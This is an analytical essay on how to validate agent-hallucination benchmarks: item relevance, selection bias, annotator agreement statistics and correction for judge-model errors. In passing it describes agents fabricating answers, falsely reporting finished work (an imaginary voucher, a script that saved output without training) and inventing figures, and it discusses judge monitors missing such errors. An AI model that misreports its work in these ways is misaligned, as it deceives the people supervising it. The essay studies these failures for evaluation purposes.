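The ratio is 1 if every expert considers the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if none do. If 8 of 10 experts consider it essential, the ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6. But if ten experts decided by tossing coins, eight or more would choose "essential" about 5.5% of the time, so in a pool of 100 irrelevant items, five or six would on average reach 0.6 by luck.

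The ratio also measures relevance, not coverage. Ten experts could agree that each of the two hundred failed lookups is essential, and every item would get a perfect 1 even if the benchmark left out other kinds of hallucination. To find out what is missing, the developer has to show the experts the blueprint as well as the items. The experts also need to share a definition of hallucination. An expert who defines it as unfaithfulness and one who defines it as a wrong result will rate the same item differently, and the developer can't tell from a low ratio whether the item is poor or the experts used different definitions.

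The fifth step produces a simpler number, the proportion of inspected items that are sound. Researchers used this measure in 2024 to assess hallucination benchmarks for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. If a reviewer checks 60 randomly chosen items and finds six faulty, the proportion is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 95%.

### Three ways to obtain items

The developers of MIRAGE-Bench started from failures. Zhang and colleagues went through failed runs on existing agent benchmarks, looking for circumstances that repeatedly led to unfaithful actions. They settled on six "risk settings" and produced items for each in a different way:

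- **Out-of-scope queries.** A simulated colleague asks for something the agent has no means of knowing. Zhang and colleagues ran an agent through tasks in a simulated company with the colleagues switched off, then had a language model, o4-mini, write three replies to each message the agent sent.
- **Unexpected transitions.** The agent's last action had no effect. To create such an item, the researchers found a step at which an agent switches chats and replaced the new page with the old one.
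- **Unachievable goals.** The instructions mention something that doesn't exist. In one source of these tasks, the missing thing is a random two-word phrase, so the agent may have to sort a list of incidents by "Company eye".
- **Ill-specified instructions.** A bug report contains a plausible but wrong diagnosis, which o4-mini wrote after seeing the correct fix.
- **Flawed history.** The agent has already repeated a useless action three or six times, or it has just run a test whose output shows that the bug is still there.
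- **Pop-ups.** An advertisement or update notice appears, with its first line tailored to the agent's task.

The researchers obtained most of these items by running agents in six existing environments, including simulated websites, an office and a code repository. They discarded failures unrelated to hallucination, as well as hallucinations unrelated to the intended setting. They then chose steps from the remaining runs at which the agent had enough information to decide correctly, and saved everything the agent would see at each one as a snapshot.

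AgentHallu's items, by contrast, are complete runs. Liu and colleagues took questions from eight datasets, covering trivia, graduate-level science, competition mathematics, general assistance and the use of software functions. They gave the questions to agents built with seven frameworks (ready-made scaffolds, some of which coordinate several agents). They removed runs that ended without an answer, then runs of only one or two steps. Four judge models then decided whether and where each of the other runs went wrong, and the researchers dropped every run on which all four agreed. Human annotators marked 443 of the remaining 693 runs as hallucinated.

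AgentHallu measures how well a model diagnoses hallucinations in agents' runs, not how often the model itself hallucinates. Each of the 13 models tested read the runs and had to decide whether the agent had hallucinated, at which step, and why. A model might be very good at finding an invented figure in another agent's run and still invent figures in its own. The score could therefore help someone choose a model to monitor agents, but not a model to act as an agent, unless further evidence showed that models that diagnose hallucinations well also hallucinate less.

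*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2026) builds on the unified definition, which requires a reference world, so it uses worlds in which a program can compute the truth. One is a set of 33 hand-made game levels on a grid, with rivers, fires, rising floods and notice boards that are sometimes wrong. The model receives a description of each level and answers questions about it, 839 in total, such as how many blue balls it can see or whether a tile will still be passable three steps later. Another is chess, with 350 questions. Most start from real puzzle positions followed by 14 random legal moves, so that the model can't rely on memorised openings.

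The remaining 529 questions in HalluWorld concern work at a computer terminal, where an agent types commands. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, attempted 110 software tasks. Liu and colleagues chose it because they expected its logs to be longer and messier than a strong agent's. A newer model, GPT-5.4, then used the logs and records of how the files had changed to write questions and answers, and rated each question from 1 to 5 for answerability and difficulty. Liu and colleagues kept the questions rated 5 for answerability and at least 4 for difficulty.

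### Questions about a log and decisions in a task

The terminal questions test a model on an agent's work that the model did not do itself. Suppose the log shows that a configuration file has moved. A model asked for the file's location may search the log carefully and answer correctly. The same model might open the old path while installing a program, because nothing drew its attention to the change. The question itself may prompt the model to look, as with asking the misdirected agent whose chat was open.

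The benchmark can also count mistakes that would not affect an agent's work. One question asks which commands changed a directory's checksum (a short code computed from its contents) but not its recorded modification time. A wrong answer is a false claim, so it counts as a hallucination under the benchmark's definition. But an agent fixing that bug might never need to know the answer.

For the grid levels, Liu and colleagues also tried asking questions during navigation. They had a single model, GPT-5.4-mini, choose all the moves so that every model got the same route. This keeps differences in navigation skill from affecting the comparison, but the models that answered the questions still weren't acting on their own beliefs. To observe them doing so, the developers would have to let each model steer and record cases in which, for example, it walks towards a door that it wrongly thinks is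 open.

MIRAGE-Bench does require the model to choose an action, but the history in each snapshot usually comes from another model. The tested model might never have made the malformed click that left the wrong chat open, or it might have got into trouble that no snapshot contains. Agents create many of their own hazards, especially in long runs, where they rely on notes and results from much earlier. Even a snapshot with a long history can't show what history the tested model would create.

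A single action can also be too little to show whether an agent hallucinates. When a simulated colleague asks an unanswerable question, some agents start searching for the answer. Zhang and colleagues mark this "incomplete" because the snapshot ends before the agent either says it can't find the answer or makes one up. They suggest that future benchmarks let the agent continue.

### Which parts of an agent's work do the items cover?

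A survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, sorts agent hallucinations by the stage at which they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication. The table compares the three benchmarks by stage. The numbers for AgentHallu are counts of hallucinated runs.

| Stage | MIRAGE-Bench | AgentHallu | HalluWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Wrong diagnoses of bugs and impossible goals | Planning errors (67) and reasoning errors (118) | Predicting the effects of moves and commands |
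| Execution | One action, such as clicking a missing button or submitting a failed fix | Tool-use errors (103) | None, as the model only answers questions |
| Perception | Pages that failed to change and pop-ups, presented as text | No separate category, though retrieval errors (82) come close | Reading a grid, a chessboard or terminal output, presented as text |
| Memory | Repeating an action already recorded in the history | No separate category | Tracking objects, captured pieces and files over many steps |
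| Communication | Replies to simulated colleagues | Incorrect messages from users (73) | Unreliable signs and characters, but no conversation with a colleague |

Together, the three benchmarks have items for every stage, but the table overstates their coverage because an entry in a cell means only that some items exist. Among HalluWorld's terminal questions, 187 test whether a model relies on an outdated value, and only 21 test whether it substitutes what it remembers about the software for what is in the log. If a model got three of those 21 wrong, its error rate would be 14%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 35% even if the questions were a random sample. Twenty-one questions can be enough to show that the problem exists, but they are hardly enough to rank models on it.

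The perception row covers only agents that read text. MIRAGE-Bench presents web pages as accessibility trees, which list a page's buttons, links and other elements as text. A pop-up's elements go at the end of the list, whereas in a screenshot the pop-up may cover the page. Eleven of the 13 models tested on these items fell for about 2% of the pop-ups or fewer, and the worst, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell for 15%. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier experiments with screenshots found agents much easier to distract. The pop-up result is therefore weak evidence that an agent using screenshots would resist pop-ups.

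None of the three benchmarks selects items by how serious the consequences of a hallucination would be. Some of MIRAGE-Bench's cases are serious, such as sending a password to the wrong person, but the items that matter most to a bank or hospital may be scarce or absent. Sorting items by the stage at which the hallucination occurs doesn't reveal this, because a misread account balance and a misread font colour both count as failures of perception.

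The blueprint also helps with cases whose relevance is doubtful. AgentHallu's category for interaction with people covers incorrect messages from the user. If a user gives a wrong date and the agent has no reason to doubt it, an expert who defines hallucination as unfaithfulness would probably reject the item, because the agent faithfully used the date it was given. Someone who wants to know whether agents check what people tell them would keep it. The category accounts for 73 of the 443 hallucinated runs, about one in six, so this choice could noticeably change what the total measures.

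Similarly, an agent that follows one of MIRAGE-Bench's wrong bug diagnoses may have overlooked evidence in the code, or may simply trust the person who gave it the task. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of misleading instructions from that of difficult bugs by using only bugs that at least three of five models had already fixed without the added diagnosis. If a model then fails, the wrong diagnosis is a more likely cause than the bug's difficulty, but it remains open whether following the diagnosis is hallucination.

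### Why an average over items is not a rate in use

Even a benchmark with relevant items in every cell wouldn't show how often an agent hallucinates at work. For that, a developer also needs to know how often each situation occurs. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the proportions of an agent's decisions that fall in each cell, and h₁, h₂ and so on are its hallucination rates there, then

overall rate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

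The number of items in a cell usually reflects convenience or design. AgentHallu, for instance, deliberately balances its mix of categories. This helps when comparing diagnosis across categories, but it means that neither the mix nor the 64% of runs marked as hallucinated estimates what happens in use.

Results from MIRAGE-Bench show that the weight given to each type of test case can decide which model looks better. A late-2024 version of GPT-4o hallucinated on 32% of the out-of-scope queries and 59% of the unachievable goals. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the same period, hallucinated on 41% of each. For an office assistant that meets four out-of-scope queries for every unachievable goal, GPT-4o's expected rate across these cases is 0.8 × 32% + 0.2 × 59%, or about 37%, and Qwen's is 41%. For a form-filling agent that meets four unachievable goals for every out-of-scope query, GPT-4o's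 rate rises to 54% while Qwen's stays at 41%. The office should prefer GPT-4o and the form-filling company should prefer Qwen, even though neither model behaves differently in a given situation.

Easy items also affect the average. GPT-4o never fell for a pop-up. Its average rate over all seven groups of items, counting the two kinds of flawed history separately, is 33%. Without the pop-ups, it is 38%. A developer who wants to find weaknesses may reasonably drop items that models rarely fail. But if the agent will meet pop-ups every day, its ability to ignore them is part of how well it performs in use.

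All the weights above also apply only to risky moments. Zhang and colleagues selected points at which hallucination was likely, so their rates don't show how often an agent reaches such a point. They also left out triggers that are rare, too indirect or specific to a model or task. In one example, an agent tries to click element "339" when the button is "a339", perhaps because most of the other labels are plain numbers. Other models handle this easily, so the item would add little to a general comparison, though it would be very useful to a company that uses the affected model. Rare triggers may also add up. If there are a hundred kinds, and each independently appears in one task per thousand, about one task in ten will contain at least one.

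A further complication is that many items may be near-copies. To enlarge MIRAGE-Bench, o4-mini rewrote the colleague's message in a snapshot and left the rest of the page alone. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the structure of the page changed, and found a difference of less than 1% between originals and variants. They present this as evidence that the synthetic pages are realistic. It does support that, at least as far as structure goes, but it also suggests that the variants may test much the same thing. If N items come in groups of k, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the items carry about as much information about the average as

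N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 200 items in groups of four and a correlation of 0.8, that is only about 59. Zhang and colleagues argue that the new messages demand different reasoning, in which case the correlation would be lower. They or anyone else with the item-level results could check this by seeing whether models tend to pass or fail whole groups.

### What happens when developers keep the items that models fail

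Benchmark developers like difficult items because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between models. The simplest way to find difficult items is to try a large pool on a model and keep those it fails. This works well for stress tests, which aim to discover how a model can fail, but it distorts failure rates and comparisons between models. The distortion depends on which model the developer used to select the items.

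Suppose models A and B each hallucinate on 200 of 1,000 items, and 100 of those items are the same. If the developer keeps only the 200 items that A failed, A's rate rises from 20% to 100%, while B's rises from 20% to 50%. Selecting items with B instead would reverse the figures. Adding more items won't help, because they are selected the same way.

Keeping only the items that a strong model fails also concentrates faulty items. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 items have a wrong answer key, and the model fails 5% of the other 980. It will fail 49 sound items, and it will be marked wrong on all 20 faulty ones if it answers them correctly. The share of valid items then falls from 98% of the original pool to 71% of the 69 items that remain. An audit of the original pool would miss this, so developers should audit again after they filter.

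AgentHallu's filter is subtler because it removes runs on which four judge models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B) agree, instead of runs on which models succeed. If all four had been right about a run, they would have agreed and the run would have been removed. So at most three were right about each remaining run, and their average accuracy on those original verdicts can't exceed 75%. Liu and colleagues then tested these four models along with nine others that had no such ceiling.

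To see how large the effect could be, suppose that four judges give yes-or-no verdicts, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will all be right on 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the runs. The filter removes these runs and the very few on which all four are wrong, and each judge is right on 66% of the rest. An equally accurate fifth judge that wasn't used in the filtering would still be right on 80% of them. In reality, some runs are harder for all judges, so the fifth judge's accuracy would fall too, but probably by less.

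AgentHallu's results suggest such an effect but don't establish it. GPT-5 identified the responsible step in 33% of hallucinated runs, while the smaller GPT-5-mini, which was not used in the filtering, identified it in 35%. However, GPT-5 was more accurate at the simpler task of judging whether a run contained a hallucination, at 71% against 66%. Testing both models on the runs from before filtering would help show whether the effect is real.

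The filter also affects a comparison with older benchmarks. Liu and colleagues report that three models' F1 scores were about 18 percentage points lower on AgentHallu than on earlier datasets for detecting hallucinations in single responses. F1 combines how many of the hallucinations a model detects with how many of its detections are correct. They attribute the gap to the length of the runs and the wider range of hallucinations. Both may well contribute, but the filter would lower the scores even if neither did, because it removes the runs on which four judges agreed.

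The filter also removes some of the hardest cases along with the easy ones. If all four judges overlooked the same invented citation, they agreed that the run was fine, and the filter dropped it before a human annotator saw it. Users of automatic monitors should arguably worry most about errors that every leading model misses.

HalluWorld filtered its terminal questions by GPT-5.4's own estimate of their difficulty, so the selection did not depend on any tested model's failures. This avoids the reversal between models A and B, but the model that wrote a question can rate it as hard for reasons that have little to do with hallucination, such as a long chain of conditions. For the grid levels, Liu and colleagues used the models' failures to pick a hard subset, made up of the 12 combinations of level and format on which at least five models had hallucination rates of 20% or more. GPT-5.5's rate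 rises from 5% on all the grid questions to 17% on this subset. Both rates are correct, but readers need to know about the selection to interpret the second. Which combinations count as hard also depends on the models tested, and one qualified even though GPT-5.5 and o3 made no mistakes on it.

Selecting test cases from a model's failures doesn't always penalise that model. In MIRAGE-Bench, many of the snapshots of repeated actions come from runs in which GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5-72B got stuck. Of the 13 models tested on these snapshots, GPT-4o-mini had the third-highest hallucination rate and Qwen2.5-72B the third-lowest. A plausible reason is that every model given a snapshot has to escape the same loop, whichever model got into it.

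Developers can favor difficult items and still estimate the hallucination rate for the original pool if they keep some easy items and record how they chose them. Suppose an agent hallucinates in 30% of 400 hard runs and 2% of 600 easy ones. Its rate over the whole pool is (120 + 12)/1,000, or 13.2%, but a benchmark of only the hard runs would give 30%. If the developers also keep a random tenth of the easy runs and count each one ten times, the expected estimate is 13.2%. This correction won't work for AgentHallu because its filter removed every run on which the judges agreed, leaving none to weight.

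### Is expert review worth the cost?

Expert review is most useful where developers have chosen items because they are difficult or because they are easy to mark, since neither property makes an item relevant. The checksum question from HalluWorld is precise, and a program can mark it. Another question in the same set is about an agent that had to fine-tune a language model. Its script counted the training examples and saved an output file but never trained anything. The tested model has to decide whether the saved file reflects any training. I expect most people who supervise agents would call this question essential, because a false report of finished work can easily deceive them, but they might well disagree about the checksum question.

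Experts can also notice when an item can no longer be answered. GPT-5.4 wrote the terminal questions from the recorded run, but the tested models see at most 60,000 characters of it, and the developers cut the middle out of longer logs. If the crucial line was in the middle, a model that answers "cannot determine" is marked wrong even though that is the correct answer for the log it saw. A reviewer would catch this by reading the shortened log, but not by reading the original.

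The main objection is the labour required. A log of 60,000 characters is about as long as 10,000 words of prose and takes about 40 minutes to read. If all 529 logs were that long, ten experts who each read every one would need about 3,500 hours in total. Existing benchmarks already use a lot of human labour for narrower purposes. Zhang and colleagues had to inspect runs by hand to find where it becomes apparent that a goal is impossible, and they acknowledge that this limits how many items they can produce. Ten annotators with graduate-level training in AI labelled the runs in AgentHallu. HalluWorld's grid and chess questions need no human labels, so its developers can produce many more of them and vary one condition at a time.

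A smaller review would provide much of the same benefit. Ten experts could rate the 48 cells of a blueprint in an afternoon, and three of them could then audit a random sample of 60 logs in about 120 hours of combined work. They would find missing cells and produce a usable estimate of the proportion of valid items, though they would miss some bad items. For a refund agent, the panel should include AI researchers as well as support staff and fraud investigators, who know which false actions cost money.

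Experts also miss some failures, because agents make mistakes that people rarely make. In one MIRAGE-Bench run, an agent that couldn't open a chat to ask its colleagues about their roles and salaries decided to fill in the project plan with assumed figures. A panel that imagined an agent as a careless employee might not have thought of this. AgentHallu addresses the problem by deriving its categories from 140 actual runs, though these cover only what those agents happened to do. The two methods work better together. Developers can use failures found in logs to add cells to the blueprint, and experts can judge how much those cells matter and which other cells are needed for failures that haven't yet appeared in the logs.

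## Do the labels record hallucination?

After an agent attempts an item, a person, a judge model or a program has to decide whether it hallucinated. Suppose the refund agent pays the right customer the right amount, then falsely tells her that it has also sent her a £10 voucher. A person who reads the whole trajectory will probably notice. A judge model may flag the run if it compares the message with the agent's tool calls. A program that compares the company's database with the expected records will mark the run as correct, because they match.

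### What each kind of label can get wrong

Human annotators are best at handling vague instructions and false claims that nobody anticipated. But they are slow and expensive, and they may lack the expertise to follow a chemistry problem or a long terminal log.

Judge models can read far more runs than people can and, unlike most programs, can handle free text. But they miss some hallucinations and flag some faithful actions, and their verdicts may depend on the wording of the prompt or on which company's model produced the run. A judge may also accept the agent's account of what it did. To guard against this, *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instructs its judge to rely on tool results and the database state, not on the agent's account. The benchmark has 258 tasks in which an agent reads images from a simulated user and then acts through simulated apps. It measures task success,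 not hallucination, but the paper checks its labels in enough detail to show how such a check works.

A rule that a program computes from the environment is perfectly reliable, since it gives the same label every time, but it may encode the wrong definition. In MM-ToolSandBox, a program compares the entries that the agent created, changed or deleted with a list of expected changes, and gives a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Among the tasks on which GPT-5.4 scored at least 0.8, the judge model marked 52% as failures, mostly because the agent had disregarded an instruction, used wrong information or caused a side effect. The program counts a misread name as one wrong field among many, even if the agent pays a stranger as a result. Requiring a perfect score would catch that error, but it still wouldn't detect the imaginary voucher.

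A rule can also produce wrong labels when its data are incomplete. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) collected 40,840 citations that twelve language models, working without tools, gave in answer to 900 questions, and looked them up in bibliographic and legal databases. The lookup agreed with a person's blind labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. It couldn't distinguish works that don't exist from works the databases don't cover, or determine whether a real work supported the claim. Academic databases omit American court decisions, for example, so treating every missing work as fabricated would have labelled real decisions as fake. Naboulsi therefore used a case-law database for legal citations and labelled the unmatched ones "unverifiable". HalluWorld's game levels avoid this problem because the program has access to everything in them.

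### What AgentHallu's annotators agreed on

Human labels can also be based on the wrong definition. In Liu and colleagues' AgentHallu, before annotators discussed their differences, they agreed on whether the agent had hallucinated in 98.9% of runs, on the category in 81.9% and on the responsible step in 77.9%.

The first figure shows only that the annotators could tell whether two answers matched. They judged whether the agent had hallucinated by comparing its final answer with the answer key, as AgentHallu's definition requires, and could have done so without reading the trajectory. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that people recognise hallucinations almost perfectly.

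Finding the responsible step takes more judgement, and agreement about it ranged from 85.4% on tool-use tasks to 69.2% on general assistance. Even these figures may be too high, because the annotators were checking suggestions from language models. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote solutions with the help of the answer key, and language models then used those solutions to propose what had gone wrong in each run. Two annotators who see the same plausible suggestion may both accept it. The developers could estimate this effect by having annotators label some runs without suggestions.

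The annotators discussed their disagreements until everyone was convinced. This probably improved the labels, but the final dataset doesn't distinguish steps that experts disputed from steps that were obvious to all of them. If the developers published the original votes, users could check whether judge models fail mainly on the disputed runs.

### Agreement when hallucinations are rare

Suppose that careful human annotators find hallucinations in 40 of 1,000 runs. Judge A flags no runs, so it disagrees with the human labels on those 40. Judge B flags 62 runs, of which 31 contain hallucinations. It therefore misses nine hallucinated runs and wrongly flags 31 others, which also makes 40 disagreements. Both judges agree with the human labels on 96% of runs, although B detects 78% of the hallucinations and A detects none.

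Cohen's kappa tries to deal with this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the chance agreement, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

To find the chance agreement pₑ, we assume each rater assigns labels at random, in the proportions they actually used. For judge B, that gives 0.96 × 0.938 + 0.04 × 0.062 = 0.903, so kappa is 0.057/0.097, or 0.59. For judge A, chance agreement equals observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

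Other statistics suit other designs or treat chance differently:

| Statistic | When it fits | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | As a plain description, when no label is rare | 96% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two raters label every item | 0 | 0.59 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Every item has the same number of ratings, possibly from different people | −0.02 | 0.59 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Some ratings are missing, or some disagreements are worse than others | −0.02 | 0.59 |
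| Gwet's AC1 | One label dominates, and the question is whether a typical item would get the same label again | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Fleiss' kappa has the same formula as Cohen's but computes chance agreement from the pooled labels of all raters. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it lets the developer decide how much each disagreement counts. This could be useful when annotators mark the step where a hallucination occurs, since two annotators who choose steps 4 and 5 disagree less than two who choose steps 4 and 11.

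AC1 addresses a weakness of kappa. If two careful annotators each flag two runs in 100 but have only one flagged run in common, they agree on 98% of the runs, yet their kappa is just 0.49. With two labels, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of runs that the raters flag. This is small when hallucinations are rare, so AC1 stays close to the percentage agreement. But for the same reason, judge A, which never detects anything, scores 0.96. AC1 is therefore a poor way to validate a judge meant to detect rare events.

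Kappa has a drawback here too, because it depends on how common hallucinations are in the sample. If half of the runs were hallucinated, judge B's kappa would rise from 0.59 to 0.74 even if its sensitivity (the share of real cases that it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of other cases that it flags) stayed the same. Reporting the two rates separately is more informative.

MM-ToolSandBox uses a second judge to check whether the simulated user behaved sensibly. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 77 of 100 runs. The annotator found fault with the user in only ten runs, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed on 90. The second judge detected four of the ten failures, and its kappa was 0.14. On the same labels, AC1 would be 0.69. Ma and colleagues reasonably argue that the simulated user is reliable because failures are so rare, but that doesn't make the judge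 better at detecting them.

AgentHallu's labels are less affected, because 64% of its runs contain hallucinations. If each annotator used the labels in roughly the final proportions, kappa would be about 0.98 for whether the agent hallucinated and 0.77 for the category of hallucination. Random guessing identifies the responsible step 8.7% of the time, and a similar correction for chance gives about 0.76 for that label.

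### Can judge models find the hallucination?

The 13 models that Liu and colleagues tested did much worse than the annotators at finding the responsible step. Under standard prompting, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it in 41.1% of hallucinated runs. GPT-5 reached 42.7% when it received the run one step at a time and had to decide after each step, but this took more than three times as many tokens.

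The models were least accurate at locating tool-use errors. The introduction to *AgentHallu* gives the best model's accuracy on these errors as 11.6%, but in the results table that is the average of the five proprietary models. The highest figure in the table is Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 19.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro located 14.6% of tool-use errors, compared with 64.4% of reasoning errors. A judge that is good at finding reasoning errors may therefore be of little help in finding a faulty tool call, which is often what an agent developer most needs to know.

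The gap between models and people partly reflects the information each had. The annotators had the answer key, worked solutions and a suggested explanation, whereas the models had only the question and the run. Four judge models had also disagreed on these runs, so accuracy on ordinary runs is probably higher. Versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the solutions that the annotators used, which could bias the labels in their favour, but the results don't show a consistent advantage. Under standard prompting, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, while GPT-5 came last of the five proprietary models.

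Liu and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade the models' explanations of what had gone wrong. On 100 explanations, its grades had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those of human raters. This supports using the grades to compare explanations, but it doesn't rule out that GPT-5 is too lenient. The correlation would be perfect even if GPT-5 graded every explanation one point higher than the human raters did.

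### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If we know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, we can try to correct the rate it reports. Ma and colleagues had three experts label the same 100 trajectories without seeing the judge's verdicts. Fleiss' kappa among the experts was 0.78, and their majority verdict was that the agent had succeeded in 44 runs. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, passed 34 runs, two of which the experts had failed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

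| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Experts fail | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The judge and the experts agree on 32 + 54 = 86 runs. Chance agreement is 0.44 × 0.34 + 0.56 × 0.66 = 0.519, so Cohen's kappa is (0.86 − 0.519)/(1 − 0.519), or 0.71. With a pass as the positive class, the judge's sensitivity is 32/44, or 0.73, and its false positive rate is 2/56, or 0.036.

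Now let p be the true success rate, s the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and q the rate that the judge reports. The judge passes a share s of the successful runs and a share f of the others:

q = sp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

For these runs, p = (0.34 − 0.036)/(0.727 − 0.036) = 0.44, which necessarily matches the experts' figure because the error rates came from the same 100 runs. The correction is useful only if the rates also hold for runs that nobody has labelled.

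This can be checked because Ma and colleagues had three judges score all the agents' runs and measured each judge's error rates on the 100 labelled ones. The table applies the correction to the strongest and weakest agents. If the error rates carried over, an agent's corrected figures would be about the same whichever judge scored it.

| Judge | Claude 4.5 Opus, reported | Claude 4.5 Opus, corrected | Qwen 3.5-4B, reported | Qwen 3.5-4B, corrected |
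|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 48.8% | 65% | 11.6% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 53.5% | 55% | 15.1% | −1% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 58.5% | 54% | 21.3% | 5% |

The correction widens the gap between the judges' rates, from about 10 percentage points for each agent in the reported rates to 11 for Opus and 13 for the small Qwen model. One corrected rate is also negative, which is impossible, and rounding it up to zero would hide the problem without fixing it.

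One problem is that 100 labelled runs are too few. With 44 successful runs, the 95% interval for Claude 4.5 Sonnet's sensitivity is about 58% to 84%, and this uncertainty alone means Opus's corrected rate could be anywhere from 56% to 83%. The labelled runs also came from only five agent configurations, all based on large models. A small model may fail in more obvious ways, in which case the 16% estimate of Gemini's false positive rate would be too high for the Qwen agent's runs. The correction is also unstable whenever s is close to f, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

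Ma and colleagues conclude more cautiously that their success rates are lower bounds because the judge is strict. This is right for most of their agents, but not for agents that rarely succeed, because the judge's false passes then outnumber the successes it misses. With these error rates, that happens when the true success rate is below about 12%. If an agent really succeeded on 5% of tasks, the judge would pass about 7%.

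A judge's errors can also inflate the measured hallucination rate when hallucinations are rare, as they may be in ordinary use. Suppose a judge flags 73% of runs that contain a hallucination and 3.6% of runs that don't. If an agent hallucinates in 2% of its runs, the judge will flag about 5% of them, and about 70% of those flags will be false.

A safer method is to label some of the new runs. Suppose the judge flags 500 of 10,000 runs. People then check a random 200 of the flagged runs and find hallucinations in 60, and check a random 1,000 of the unflagged runs and find hallucinations in 6. The estimated total is 0.30 × 500 + 0.006 × 9,500 = 207 hallucinated runs, or about 2%. This method doesn't assume that the judge's old error rates still apply. The estimate for the unflagged runs is quite uncertain because it rests on only six cases, but the developer can see that and label more.

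### How far can we trust MIRAGE-Bench's rates?

MIRAGE-Bench uses a judge model, o4-mini, to label each response as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. In one item, a simulated colleague asks which department organised a meeting, and the agent has no way of knowing. DeepSeek-chat replied that it was the engineering department, and the judge labelled this a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Flash put the question to the person who had assigned the task, and the judge labelled this faithful.

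Zhang and colleagues checked the judge against human labels on 160 responses, divided about evenly among the three classes. The judge agreed with the human label on 75.6% of all responses and 78.9% of the hallucinated ones. If the classes were exactly even, chance agreement would be one third and kappa about 0.63. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested as an alternative judge, agreed with the human label on 89.5% of the hallucinated responses.

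To correct the benchmark's hallucination rates, we would also need the judge's false positive rate, which the validation doesn't include, but we can put limits on it. If about 53 of the 160 responses were hallucinated and the judge got 42 of those right, then it got about 79 of the other 107 right and 28 wrong. Some of the 28 may be confusions between "faithful" and "incomplete", which don't affect the hallucination rate. The false positive rate is therefore between 0, if all 28 are such confusions, and 26%, if none are.

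GPT-4o's reported hallucination rate across the benchmark is 33.9%. With a false positive rate of 0, the corrected rate is 0.339/0.789, or 43%. With a false positive rate of 26%, it is (0.339 − 0.26)/(0.789 − 0.26), or 15%. So even if the error rates on these 160 responses hold for the whole benchmark, GPT-4o's true hallucination rate on it could be anywhere from about 15% to 43%. Publishing the full table of judge labels against human labels would narrow this range considerably.

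The judge isn't fully consistent with itself either. Zhang and colleagues reran it twice with some randomness in its output, and it repeated its original score on 84.9% and 81.9% of responses. When they rearranged the sections and headings of its prompt without changing the meaning, 12.5% of the scores changed with one arrangement and 22.5% with another. They conclude that the judge is largely stable. That seems fair for large differences between models, but GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B are only 1.5 points apart overall.

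For unanswerable questions, even a perfectly consistent judge following the scoring instructions would give the lowest score to an agent that makes up an answer, ignores the colleague's message, or ends the task too soon. All three behaviors can be unfaithful to the agent's instructions or observations, so the rule fits MIRAGE-Bench's definition of hallucination. But the resulting rate overstates how often the agent makes things up, and agreement between judges and people using the same instructions would not reveal this.

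### When the judge's errors differ between agents

If a judge has the same error rates for every agent, its mistakes change the scores but not the ranking, since a higher true hallucination rate always leads to a higher reported one. Comparisons can be misleading when the error rates differ between agents.

This happened in Naboulsi's study, which tested, among other things, whether asking a model for citations leads to more fabrication than asking for an equally long answer without mentioning citations. In models that had been through post-training (the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant), the original labels gave a difference of 12.6 percentage points. But the original procedure accepted any citation that the databases appeared to confirm, and some of those confirmations were wrong. Models gave more citations when asked for them, so the procedure missed more fabrications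 in those answers than in the others. After Naboulsi had the doubtful citations judged again, the difference rose to 28.4 points.

The judge in that study was a language model that searched the web, and its searches became less reliable while Naboulsi was collecting data. It then failed to confirm some real works, which biased its labels towards "fabricated". An agent benchmark whose judge uses live tools could have the same problem, and two agents tested a month apart might get different scores for that reason alone. Only one person produced Naboulsi's human labels, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement between the judge and the annotator came from the annotator's mistakes.

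A judge may also favour agents built on related models. In MM-ToolSandBox, the Qwen judge gave Qwen agents success rates that were on average 6.8 points higher than those from the Gemini 3.0 Flash judge, but gave other agents rates only 1.3 points higher. Ma and colleagues found no such favouritism in Claude 4.5 Sonnet, their main judge. They also found that the three judges ranked the agents almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. This agreement makes the large differences between agents more credible, though the judges could still make the same mistakes.

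The length of a run can also affect how well a judge performs. In AgentHallu, GPT-5 located the responsible step in 40.3% of hallucinated runs with five steps or fewer, but only 23.9% of those with 11 or more. If judges also miss more hallucinations in long runs, an agent that takes many steps will look more truthful than one that finishes quickly, even if both hallucinate equally often. Developers can check for this by measuring the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate separately for each agent they compare.

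### Can reliability statistics replace human labels?

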